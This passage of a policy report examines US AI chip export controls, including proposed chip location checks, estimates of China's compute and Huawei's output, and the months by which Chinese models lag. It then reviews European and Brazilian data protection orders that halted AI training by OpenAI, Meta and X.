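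The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the requirements “new, untested, and potentially infeasible”. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. He concedes that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work are strong evidence that timed replies are feasible. It is unclear whether a determined smuggler could defeat them, because nobody has tried them at scale.

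Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, arguing publicly in August 2025 that back doors and kill switches would give hackers and hostile states a way into chips. Supporters of location checks can respond that timing a chip's reply requires neither, because the chip only signs a message and nobody gains the power to read its data or turn it off. This answers most of the objection, though any new software on a chip can contain mistakes, and foreign customers may not believe that the function does nothing more. Beijing was already raising security concerns about the H20 in 2025.

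The privacy objection is stronger against some checks than others. A reply time only places a chip within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide, and it reveals nothing about the model running on the chip. Random returns need a register of owners and addresses, which would also make timed replies more reliable. Such a register would show where the world's AI data centres are, and competitors and foreign intelligence services would want it. Site visits and rental audits expose even more about a company's business. The act's sponsors would best meet the privacy objection by choosing timed replies, although industry has attacked that method most.

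Opponents also worry that buyers will go elsewhere. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, compares the Chip Security Act with a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers began selling satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. The author, who voted for that law, notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. The comparison is imperfect because the satellite rules made sales harder, whereas the Chip Security Act mainly adds a check to sales that BIS already permits. An honest buyer in Malaysia would lose little, and might gain if BIS became more willing to approve exports that it could verify. But some honest buyers will dislike having an American company record where their chips are, and they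 could buy from Huawei instead if it can supply enough.

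## What the chip limits have done to Chinese AI

Huawei cannot yet make enough AI chips for Chinese buyers, let alone for customers in Malaysia. Whether that shortage makes the chip limits a success depends on what Washington wanted from them. In 2022 BIS had two aims, to preserve the American lead and to slow China, above all in defence, but it put no figure on either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead how far ahead would be enough, and getting no clear answer. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that analysts alternately praise and condemn the controls because there are no agreed measures of success. The results also differ widely between compute, chipmaking and finished models.

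### China's share of the world's compute

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies own or rent. It estimates the total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, out of an assumed 20 million worldwide.

| Where the compute comes from | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
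| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figures for legal purchases and Chinese chips come largely from company reports. Those for smuggling and renting come from simulations with assumed inputs, and news of the Super Micro case alone raised the estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The low and high ends of the total match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. This range is probably too wide, because the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

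A companion article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and its result was nearly the same. The two estimates were compared only after both were finished. A Chinese official also said in a speech that the country had 1,590,000 petaflops (thousand trillion operations a second) of AI compute at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

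Without the rented chips, China's share is about 9 per cent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* similarly estimates from customs records that about 10 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States, about a sevenfold American advantage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a fivefold advantage among the large clusters it tracked, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the current advantage at about sixteenfold. CSIS's estimate for the end of 2025 is only threefold because it compared the number of chips, 14.3 million against 4.6 million, and the average American chip is more powerful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates ownership but leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, which makes the American lead look larger than it is.

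China's AI data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What H200 sales would change

The gap is much wider for newly made chips. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would if nobody exported or smuggled AI chips to China. The lower figure compares the chips' performance in 8-bit calculations. The higher figure assumes that American developers make full use of 4-bit calculations, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips support but the older Hopper chips, including the H200, do not.

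With unlimited H200 sales, the institute expected the advantage to fall to between 4.0 and 1.3 for 8-bit calculations, or between 6.7 and 2.1 for 4-bit calculations. These ranges cover nine scenarios for Chinese demand and chip supply. In each, Chinese companies spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on Blackwell chips, but the money buys only 70 per cent as much computing power. The Chinese government adds up to US$15 billion in subsidies. Some scenarios also assume that factories cannot expand, so each H200 for China means fewer Blackwells for American customers.

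Neither the total ban nor the unlimited sales happened. Beijing kept out most of the H200s, which the institute had expected Chinese companies to buy in large numbers because Beijing had not yet restricted them. The chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had about as much computing power as Huawei's estimated output for the whole year, but only about a tenth of them had shipped by late October. The institute's estimate is still useful for judging how much difference the American limit could make in a year when Beijing allows the purchases.

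### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. The average Nvidia chip is nearly seven times as powerful, so Huawei's output would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, also put the figure for 2026 at 4 per cent, but assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

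High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei makes in 2026, only about 240,000 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half will use a slower kind of memory that suits only part of inference, and the rest will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, also used processor dies from TSMC. Output so far therefore overstates what China can make alone, and the effect of the memory restriction is only now becoming visible, about two years after it began. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia through 2028.

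The next limit is chipmaking equipment. Export controls keep the best lithography machines from SMIC, the Chinese company that makes most of Huawei's processors. SMIC has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which is slow and expensive. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 224 million. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made machines to remove this limit before 2030. It estimates that between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese memory makers expand, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

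Huawei compensates by joining more chips together. It plans to sell systems of 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. Connections between distant chips in such a system are slower, so performance depends heavily on software, where Huawei is years behind. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei chips, which government officials had encouraged it to use. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

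Huawei can grow a lot and still remain far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production. That is at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's present output. In that scenario, the controls would have preserved the American lead, but China would still have enough chips for any one model that exists today.

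### How far behind the models are

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. In the autumn of 2026, the lag was six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours.

Estimates for particular models vary around that figure. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind. Two of the benchmarks used tasks that the developer could not have trained on. In July CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, to be similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of about six months. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag of both Chinese models at four to seven months, down from six to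 ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

The institutes therefore roughly agree on the size of the gap but not on whether it is growing. CAISI saw it widening in May, while an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. Rankings on a given day are even less reliable. Kimi K3, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on the same index in July and ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

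In November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of that gap comes from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. Seven months earlier, Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the two countries' best models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). A small gap in scores can still mean a lag of months, especially on tests where the leading models all score near the top.

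The lag also differs by subject. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched the best American models in mathematics, but Kimi K3 was far behind them at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI gives the cyber result a larger margin of error because it comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. The result is weak evidence, but it is among the few public measurements relevant to the military aim of the controls.

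### Why a large gap in chips gives a lag of months

The main explanation is that a follower's lag depends on the logarithm of the leader's compute advantage. If the leader's effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year, a sevenfold advantage puts the follower 7 to 10 months behind, and a 16-fold advantage puts it 10 to 14 months behind.

The measured lag of six and a half months is below both ranges. It corresponds to only a 3.5- to 6.3-fold advantage in effective compute, so Chinese developers are probably making up for some of their chip shortage.

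National totals can mislead because no company trains a model on all of its country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that Google has about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. It argues that the compute in a single project is what counts, so China could catch up, or even lead, if it concentrated its chips better than the United States does.

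Chinese developers also use American chips abroad. Moonshot rents computing power for training and prefers overseas providers, according to a person familiar with its operations quoted by Reuters in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. This suggests that Chinese developers can train large models on rented chips, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres.

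Distillation from American models also saves compute. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic has counted nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it links to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, but that count doesn't measure how much the developers gained. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to its own changes in architecture, and Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

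Some developers also build models with a narrower range of abilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai's main models handle only text and focus on the most valuable uses, which makes them easier to train. It adds that American data companies are selling training material to Chinese laboratories. A model built this way can come close to the leading models on a coding benchmark, while its developer remains much further behind in the range of things its products can do.

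Benchmarks also test one copy of a model, whereas a company needs enough chips to run many copies for its customers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Low prices and free downloads explain some of that gap, but a shortage of chips for inference also limits how many customers a company can serve. The lag in months therefore leaves out part of what the controls may have achieved.

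### The case that the limits work

The best evidence comes from inside the Chinese companies. The person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. The person said that capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall, and that the next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had hoped to finish its next large model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but another source said the November rule on rented chips could push it into 2027.

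Unlike national ratios, these accounts link a particular loss of compute to a particular delay, but they are forecasts from unnamed people. The November rule does not cut Moonshot off completely, and the company is already looking for capacity in Europe. The same sources attribute the delays at both companies partly to better American defences against distillation, so a late Kimi K4 would not alone prove that the chip rule had worked.

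Supporters also cite the compute ratio. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been “the primary constraint on China’s AI progress”. The ratio shows that the US has far more compute, but it doesn't show that the controls caused the difference, and critics dispute how much the difference matters.

### The case that they fail or backfire

Days before Moonshot released Kimi K3, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories had too little compute to reach the frontier. Early assessments put the model, built by a company with about 300 employees, level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, though still behind the very best. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, argued that scarcity had forced Moonshot to innovate. The company had built its own software for using chips efficiently because it did not have enough of them.

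Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team had made up for much of the deficit, but added that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Kimi K3 was therefore a weak test of what a developer can do without American hardware. It also cost US$0.94 a task to run, not much less than the US$1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Once Moonshot publishes an efficient method, American companies can use it on many more chips, so scarcity may speed up AI development everywhere without changing the gap much.

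Other critics say the limits have accelerated Chinese self-sufficiency. *Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, reports that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from US$340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to US$4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI describes how this growth could reinforce itself. The controls push Chinese developers to use Huawei's chips, their work exposes faults in the software, and Huawei fixes them, which attracts more developers. DeepSeek is now adapting its code to Huawei's system.

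The usual reply is that Beijing would have favoured Chinese chips anyway. The Institute for Progress points to procurement rules and to Beijing's restrictions on weaker Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 also depended on foreign memory and processor dies. The American restrictions partly work against each other, because the limits on finished chips send customers to Huawei while the limits on memory and machinery keep Huawei from meeting that demand. The argument that restrictions push China towards self-sufficiency is therefore strongest against a policy that blocks finished chips but allows exports of parts and equipment.

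American companies lose sales too. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* warns that strict controls may be ineffective while cutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. It assumed that AI progress had reached a plateau, which the models of 2026 have disproved, but the commercial objection does not depend on that assumption. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024) studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell relative to the market, losing about US$130 billion in combined value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined. The suppliers also tended to drop other Chinese customers, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with buyers at home or in friendly countries.

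Losing sales to China is a real cost for chipmakers, but it may not apply to Nvidia, which Del Sozzo and colleagues note was worth US$4.5 trillion in early 2026. While AI chips are scarce, a company that cannot sell to China can sell to other buyers. The loss would matter more if supply caught up with demand, or if Huawei used its protected home market to build an export business.

The controls may also have helped spread Chinese AI abroad by encouraging Chinese companies to give their models away. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, thinks the companies publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. Ball thinks a bigger reason Beijing allows this is that officials don't see the risks. The House committee thinks the releases are a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and it found that Chinese models were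 already widely used across the American economy.

A large, stable compute advantage should produce a lead of roughly several months, though critics also object that the American lead never lasts long. A lead of that length is a reasonable result if Washington wanted its own companies and armed forces to get each capability first, but a poor one if it wanted to keep a capability from China for years.

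### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the available data do not allow even a simple before-and-after comparison. Epoch AI's record of China's lag behind the United States starts in 2023, after the first rules took effect. ChatGPT was released less than two months after those rules, and the investment boom that followed changed the demand for chips in both countries.

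Under the lag formula, the controls can explain the whole lag only if Chinese developers would have had 3.5 to 6.3 times as much effective compute without them. If they would have had only twice as much, the lag would be 2.4 to 3.6 months shorter. AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, so China might have trailed even under free trade. But the low spending is partly an effect of the controls, because Chinese companies cannot buy the chips that the controls ban.

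Each study relies on an assumption where evidence is missing. The Institute for Progress compares a hypothetical year without chip exports or smuggling with years in which Chinese companies buy as many chips as they can afford. Epoch AI projects Huawei's output from memory supplies under the present rules, but does not estimate what Huawei would make if it could buy freely. CSIS treats compute as the main measure of the competition, which assumes that a lead in chips turns into a lead in AI. Crosignani and colleagues assume that the affected suppliers would otherwise have fared like comparable firms, although the US government may have targeted the trade that was growing fastest.

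It is unclear whether the controls have helped or hurt Huawei overall. Without them, Huawei could have used TSMC to make its processors and bought the best South Korean memory, so its chips would be much better. But it would also have competed with Nvidia for Chinese developers, who, as Epoch AI notes, still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

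## Orders to stop training on personal data

Data protection authorities can also make a developer stop training, but their purpose is to protect the people whose data the developer uses. They regulate anyone who processes personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Most of their interventions since 2023 have lasted weeks or months. They usually ended when the company explained more clearly how it used people's data and made it easier for them to refuse.

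### Who can order a stop, and for how long

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority temporarily or permanently limit the processing of personal data, or ban it. Under a system known as the one-stop shop, the authority in the member state where a company has its main European base leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority leads for many of the largest American companies, including Meta and X.

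Under Article 66 of the GDPR, another country's authority can act alone only in exceptional circumstances, when there is an urgent need to protect people's rights (RGPD, *Article 66 Urgency procedure*). Its measure applies only in its own country and lasts at most three months. For a longer-lasting measure, the authority can ask for an urgent decision from the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit. The Board has two weeks to answer.

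In May 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority temporarily barred Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, according to JD Supra. The European Data Protection Board declined to order final measures, so the ban expired.

The timetable will tighten in April 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) starts to apply. An authority will then have to refer the matter to the Board at least four weeks before its own measure expires, which leaves about nine weeks to prepare a case even if the measure runs for the full three months. The regulation also makes urgency easier to establish when the lead authority is slow. The law will presume that the need is urgent if the lead authority extends its deadline, hears from another authority that people's rights need protection, and then misses the new deadline.

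The three-month limit does not apply when a company has no European base, because there is no lead authority to bypass. Fines for ignoring an order can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment information, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The regulator objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. Garante Privacy (2024) also notes that ChatGPT gave false information about people and had no age check, although OpenAI meant it for users over 13.

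The Garante's president issued the order alone, under an Italian urgency procedure. According to Il Foglio (2023), such an order lapses unless the full board of four confirms it within a month, and the board confirmed this one on 8 April. The order took effect at once and gave OpenAI 20 days to respond, according to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023). OpenAI complied by blocking Italian users, so a rule about data took a finished product off the market in Italy. The models OpenAI had already trained kept running everywhere else.

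OpenAI asked for a meeting on 3 April and spoke to the board by video two days later. On 11 April the board published its terms, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). By 30 April OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, addressed to non-users as well as users;
- let people in Italy object to its use of data about them that it had obtained from others;
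- let them correct false statements about themselves, or have their data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show the notice to new users before they registered and to existing users when they came back;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
- let users object to training on their own data, if it chose legitimate interest;
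- ask all users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan by 31 May for verifying users' ages instead of just asking how old they are.

Nearly all later cases depend on legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it has a genuine need that people's rights do not outweigh. People can object to this use. The Garante left the choice of legal ground to OpenAI and kept the power to review it, so the central legal question stayed open.

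On 28 April, 29 days after the order, the Garante announced that ChatGPT was available in Italy again. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with getting OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, and argues that OpenAI would not have made such changes voluntarily. But the conditions did not require OpenAI to retrain any models, and it had to delete data it had already collected only if someone asked.

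The investigation took far longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine and ordered a six-month media campaign. One alleged breach was that OpenAI had never launched the earlier campaign due in May 2023, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). If so, the Garante lost most of its leverage by restoring the service before that campaign was due.

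The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI had gained a recognised Irish base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante decided on the fine, and the court held that the whole case should then have gone to Ireland. The allegations remain open there. ADVANT Nctm notes that emergency measures under Article 66 are an exception to this rule, so national authorities can still act quickly, but the judgment makes it harder for them to complete the cases they open. PPC Land sees a structural weakness in European enforcement. At the least, the ruling gives a company under investigation a reason to base itself in the country whose regulator it prefers.

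### What the ban cost Italian programmers

Italy's block on ChatGPT let economists compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries who still had access. In the earliest study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Among users affiliated with an organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change.

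The same economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied over 36,000 users. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output in the first four working days of the ban, though Italians closed fewer of the problems listed in their projects. Less experienced users produced more, and project owners accepted more of their code. A possible reason is that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code whose errors they could not recognise. That explanation fits the models of early 2023 but probably not those of 2026.

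*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used a longer window than four days, following 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. The study found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4 per cent and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent. It also found that ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most, the opposite of the earlier result. The longer window is better for measuring a lasting effect, although it leaves more time for unrelated events to affect one country and not the others. A productivity loss of around 6 per cent for four weeks seems a more reasonable estimate than either a halving or no loss.

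Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a relative scale from 0 to 100. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. The order did not protect anyone who reached ChatGPT in these ways, because they were still giving OpenAI their conversations.

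These harms came from losing the service. An order that forbids only training leaves the existing product running, and regulators later mostly chose this kind of order.

### Brazil, Meta and X

Meta changed its privacy policy so that from 26 June 2024 it could train AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its platforms. Facebook alone had about 102 million active users in Brazil. On 2 July the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop at once. It cited an imminent risk of serious damage to people's rights that would be irreparable or hard to repair.

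Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains why the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, ordered Meta to stop training on personal data. Public posts and photos can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not allow companies to use such sensitive data on the ground of legitimate interest. Even for other data, people who had posted for friends and family, sometimes years earlier, could not have expected Meta to train a model on it. Meta had told Europeans about the change by email and in its apps, but Brazilians could learn of it only from its privacy pages. To opt out, they had to go through eight steps to reach a form. The ANPD also found that Meta had not shown how the training served the interests of children, as Brazilian law requires.

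Meta had five working days to prove compliance and faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about US$9,000) for each day it was late. A full year of fines would total about US$3.2 million, a small sum for Meta. The company called the order a step backwards for innovation and competition that would delay the benefits of AI for Brazilians. Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Prevents Meta from Using People to Power Its AI* welcomed the order, above all for children. The group had reported in June that developers were using personal photos of Brazilian children to build AI tools, and that other people then used such tools to make malicious fakes.

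Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider. The ANPD refused on 10 July because Meta had described improvements without giving dates or evidence of progress. But it gave Meta five more working days to confirm that it had fully stopped, accepting that this was not technically possible by the original deadline. On 30 August, after 59 days, the ANPD lifted the order in return for a compliance plan. Under the plan, Meta would notify users by email and in its apps at least 30 days before training, shorten the opt-out process and open it to non-users, and replace identifying details with codes early in training. The ban on using data from people under 18 stayed in force.

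The ANPD again left open whether legitimate interest was a valid ground. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that it is also unclear whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the order and, if so, what would happen to that data. This gap is serious because the ANPD had justified the order by the risk of irreparable damage.

The exclusion of minors may also protect fewer children than it seems to. Digital Policy Alert describes Meta's commitment as covering the accounts of users under 18. Many of the photos Human Rights Watch had found came from parents' blogs and professional photographers. A rule based on the account holder's age would not cover a photo of a child on a parent's account.

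In December 2024 the ANPD issued an order against X, which had opted all its users into training for its chatbot Grok without telling them. Its ban on training covered only children's data. According to Human Rights Watch's *Brazil Bans X from Using Children to Power Its AI*, X had five working days to stop training on this data or sharing it with others for training, and ten to remove from its privacy policy any right to use Brazilians' data for unspecified purposes.

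### Ireland's court case over Grok

X began training AI on European users' public posts on 7 May 2024, and a user noticed the setting that allowed this in July. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had been discussing AI training with the company. In August the DPC applied to the High Court under section 134 of the Irish Data Protection Act, which lets it seek an order suspending data processing when the need is urgent. The DPC had never used this power before, and no other lead authority in Europe had taken such action.

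In Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024), the regulator announced on 8 August that X would stop using personal data from the public posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. In September X agreed to keep to those terms permanently, and the court struck out the case without having to rule on it, as Law Society Gazette's *DPC welcomes end of AI action against X* (2024) reported.

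This case did more than the others about data that a company had already taken. But it covered posts X had processed over about 12 weeks, and neither announcement mentions retraining any model that had learned from them. The privacy group noyb complained that the DPC had not pursued the core violations, and filed complaints with nine other authorities (Decision Marketing, *Musk bows to pressure to ditch ‘illegal’ AI training plan*). A settlement ends the conduct faster than a trial, but it leaves no judgment that would bind X or anyone else. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training (Gerke, *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*).

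### Meta's pause in Europe

Meta paused its plans to train AI on personal data in Europe without being ordered to. It had told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in March 2024 that it planned to train on public posts by adults in the EU, and had given people until 26 June to opt out. On 14 June the DPC announced that Meta had agreed to wait. Hamburg's data protection authority had supported the DPC, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. Meta also paused its plans in Britain.

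The DPC used the time to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion that would apply across Europe. In December 2024, the Board accepted that developers could rely on legitimate interest if they had a lawful purpose, needed the personal data for it and did not override people's rights. It also said that a trained model is not automatically anonymous, and confirmed that an authority could order a company to delete the dataset or even the model after unlawful training. No authority had used that power in the cases against OpenAI, Meta or X.

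Meta restarted on 27 May 2025, more than 11 months after the pause began. RTÉ lists clearer notices, an easier objection form and a longer notice period among the changes, and says the DPC required Meta to report in October on how well its safeguards were working. Meta also removed some identifying details from the data and filtered the model's output. Cross-Border Data Forum says these conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original proposal. That is fair as regards the safeguards, but Meta still used adults' public posts unless they objected, as it had originally proposed. IDPC's *Meta to Use Facebook and Instagram Personal Data for AI Training* (2025), a notice from Malta's regulator, says this included past as well as future posts. The pause therefore delayed Meta but hardly reduced the data it could use, except where people used the extra time to object or make their posts private.

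Two German courts refused to stop Meta from restarting its training. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne rejected a consumer organisation's urgent application, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In August a court in Schleswig rejected a Dutch foundation's application because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. Neither ruling finally settles whether the training is lawful, but they suggest that it is hard to win an emergency order against a company that has just spent a year negotiating with its regulator.

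### Orders and agreements since 2025

Regulators have issued few new orders since then. The main exception is Italy's ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which began in January 2025 and was still in force in March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. OpenAI restored its Italian service within a month by negotiating, but an interim order can continue with no obvious end if a company refuses to negotiate.

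Ireland's Data Protection Commission prefers to intervene before training begins. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies show the regulator their plans and it raises objections before they launch. In March 2025, for example, LinkedIn told the regulator that it wanted to start training on members' data that November. The regulator found several risks and recommended changes (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training*, 2025).

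This approach has recently produced its most protective result. AI agents can read their users' email and messages, including those sent by people who have never heard of the agent. In late October 2026 X's agent, Grok Bot, began collecting such third-party data for training. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. On 4 December the regulator announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private communications that their agents could reach. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) says that such training does not comply with the GDPR. The regulator did not name the companies, so outsiders cannot easily check whether they keep their word.

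### How well the orders protected people

| Case | How long the stop lasted | What the company changed | Data it had already used |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in Italy, 2023 | 29 days, for the whole service | Notice, tools to object and correct, self-declared age check | Erasure on request |
| Meta in Brazil, 2024 | 59 days | Advance notice, shorter opt-out, exclusion of minors | Unclear |
| X in Ireland, 2024 | Permanent, for about 12 weeks' posts | Stopped using those posts | No announced retraining |
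| X in Brazil, 2024 | No announced end | Exclusion of children's data | Unclear |
| Meta in the EU, 2024 to 2025 | More than 11 months | Clearer notices, easier objection, technical safeguards | None from this plan, since training had not begun |

The orders worked well for stopping suspected unlawful conduct quickly. OpenAI, Meta and X all stopped within days or weeks, and the Italian and Brazilian regulators got concrete changes before they let the companies resume. The orders were less effective at keeping a full remedy available, because once a company has trained a model on somebody's posts, an opt-out only keeps those posts out of the next model. Meta's European pause and the agreements on private messages therefore protected people better than Italy's ban, although they involved no formal order.

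Opt-outs also require people to act to protect their own data. Shortening the process from eight steps to a few clicks helps those who know about the form, but does less for a non-user whose photo appears in a friend's post and who never receives the notice. Excluding minors does not require anyone to fill in a form, so it is the strongest of the standard conditions, provided that it covers children who appear on other people's accounts.

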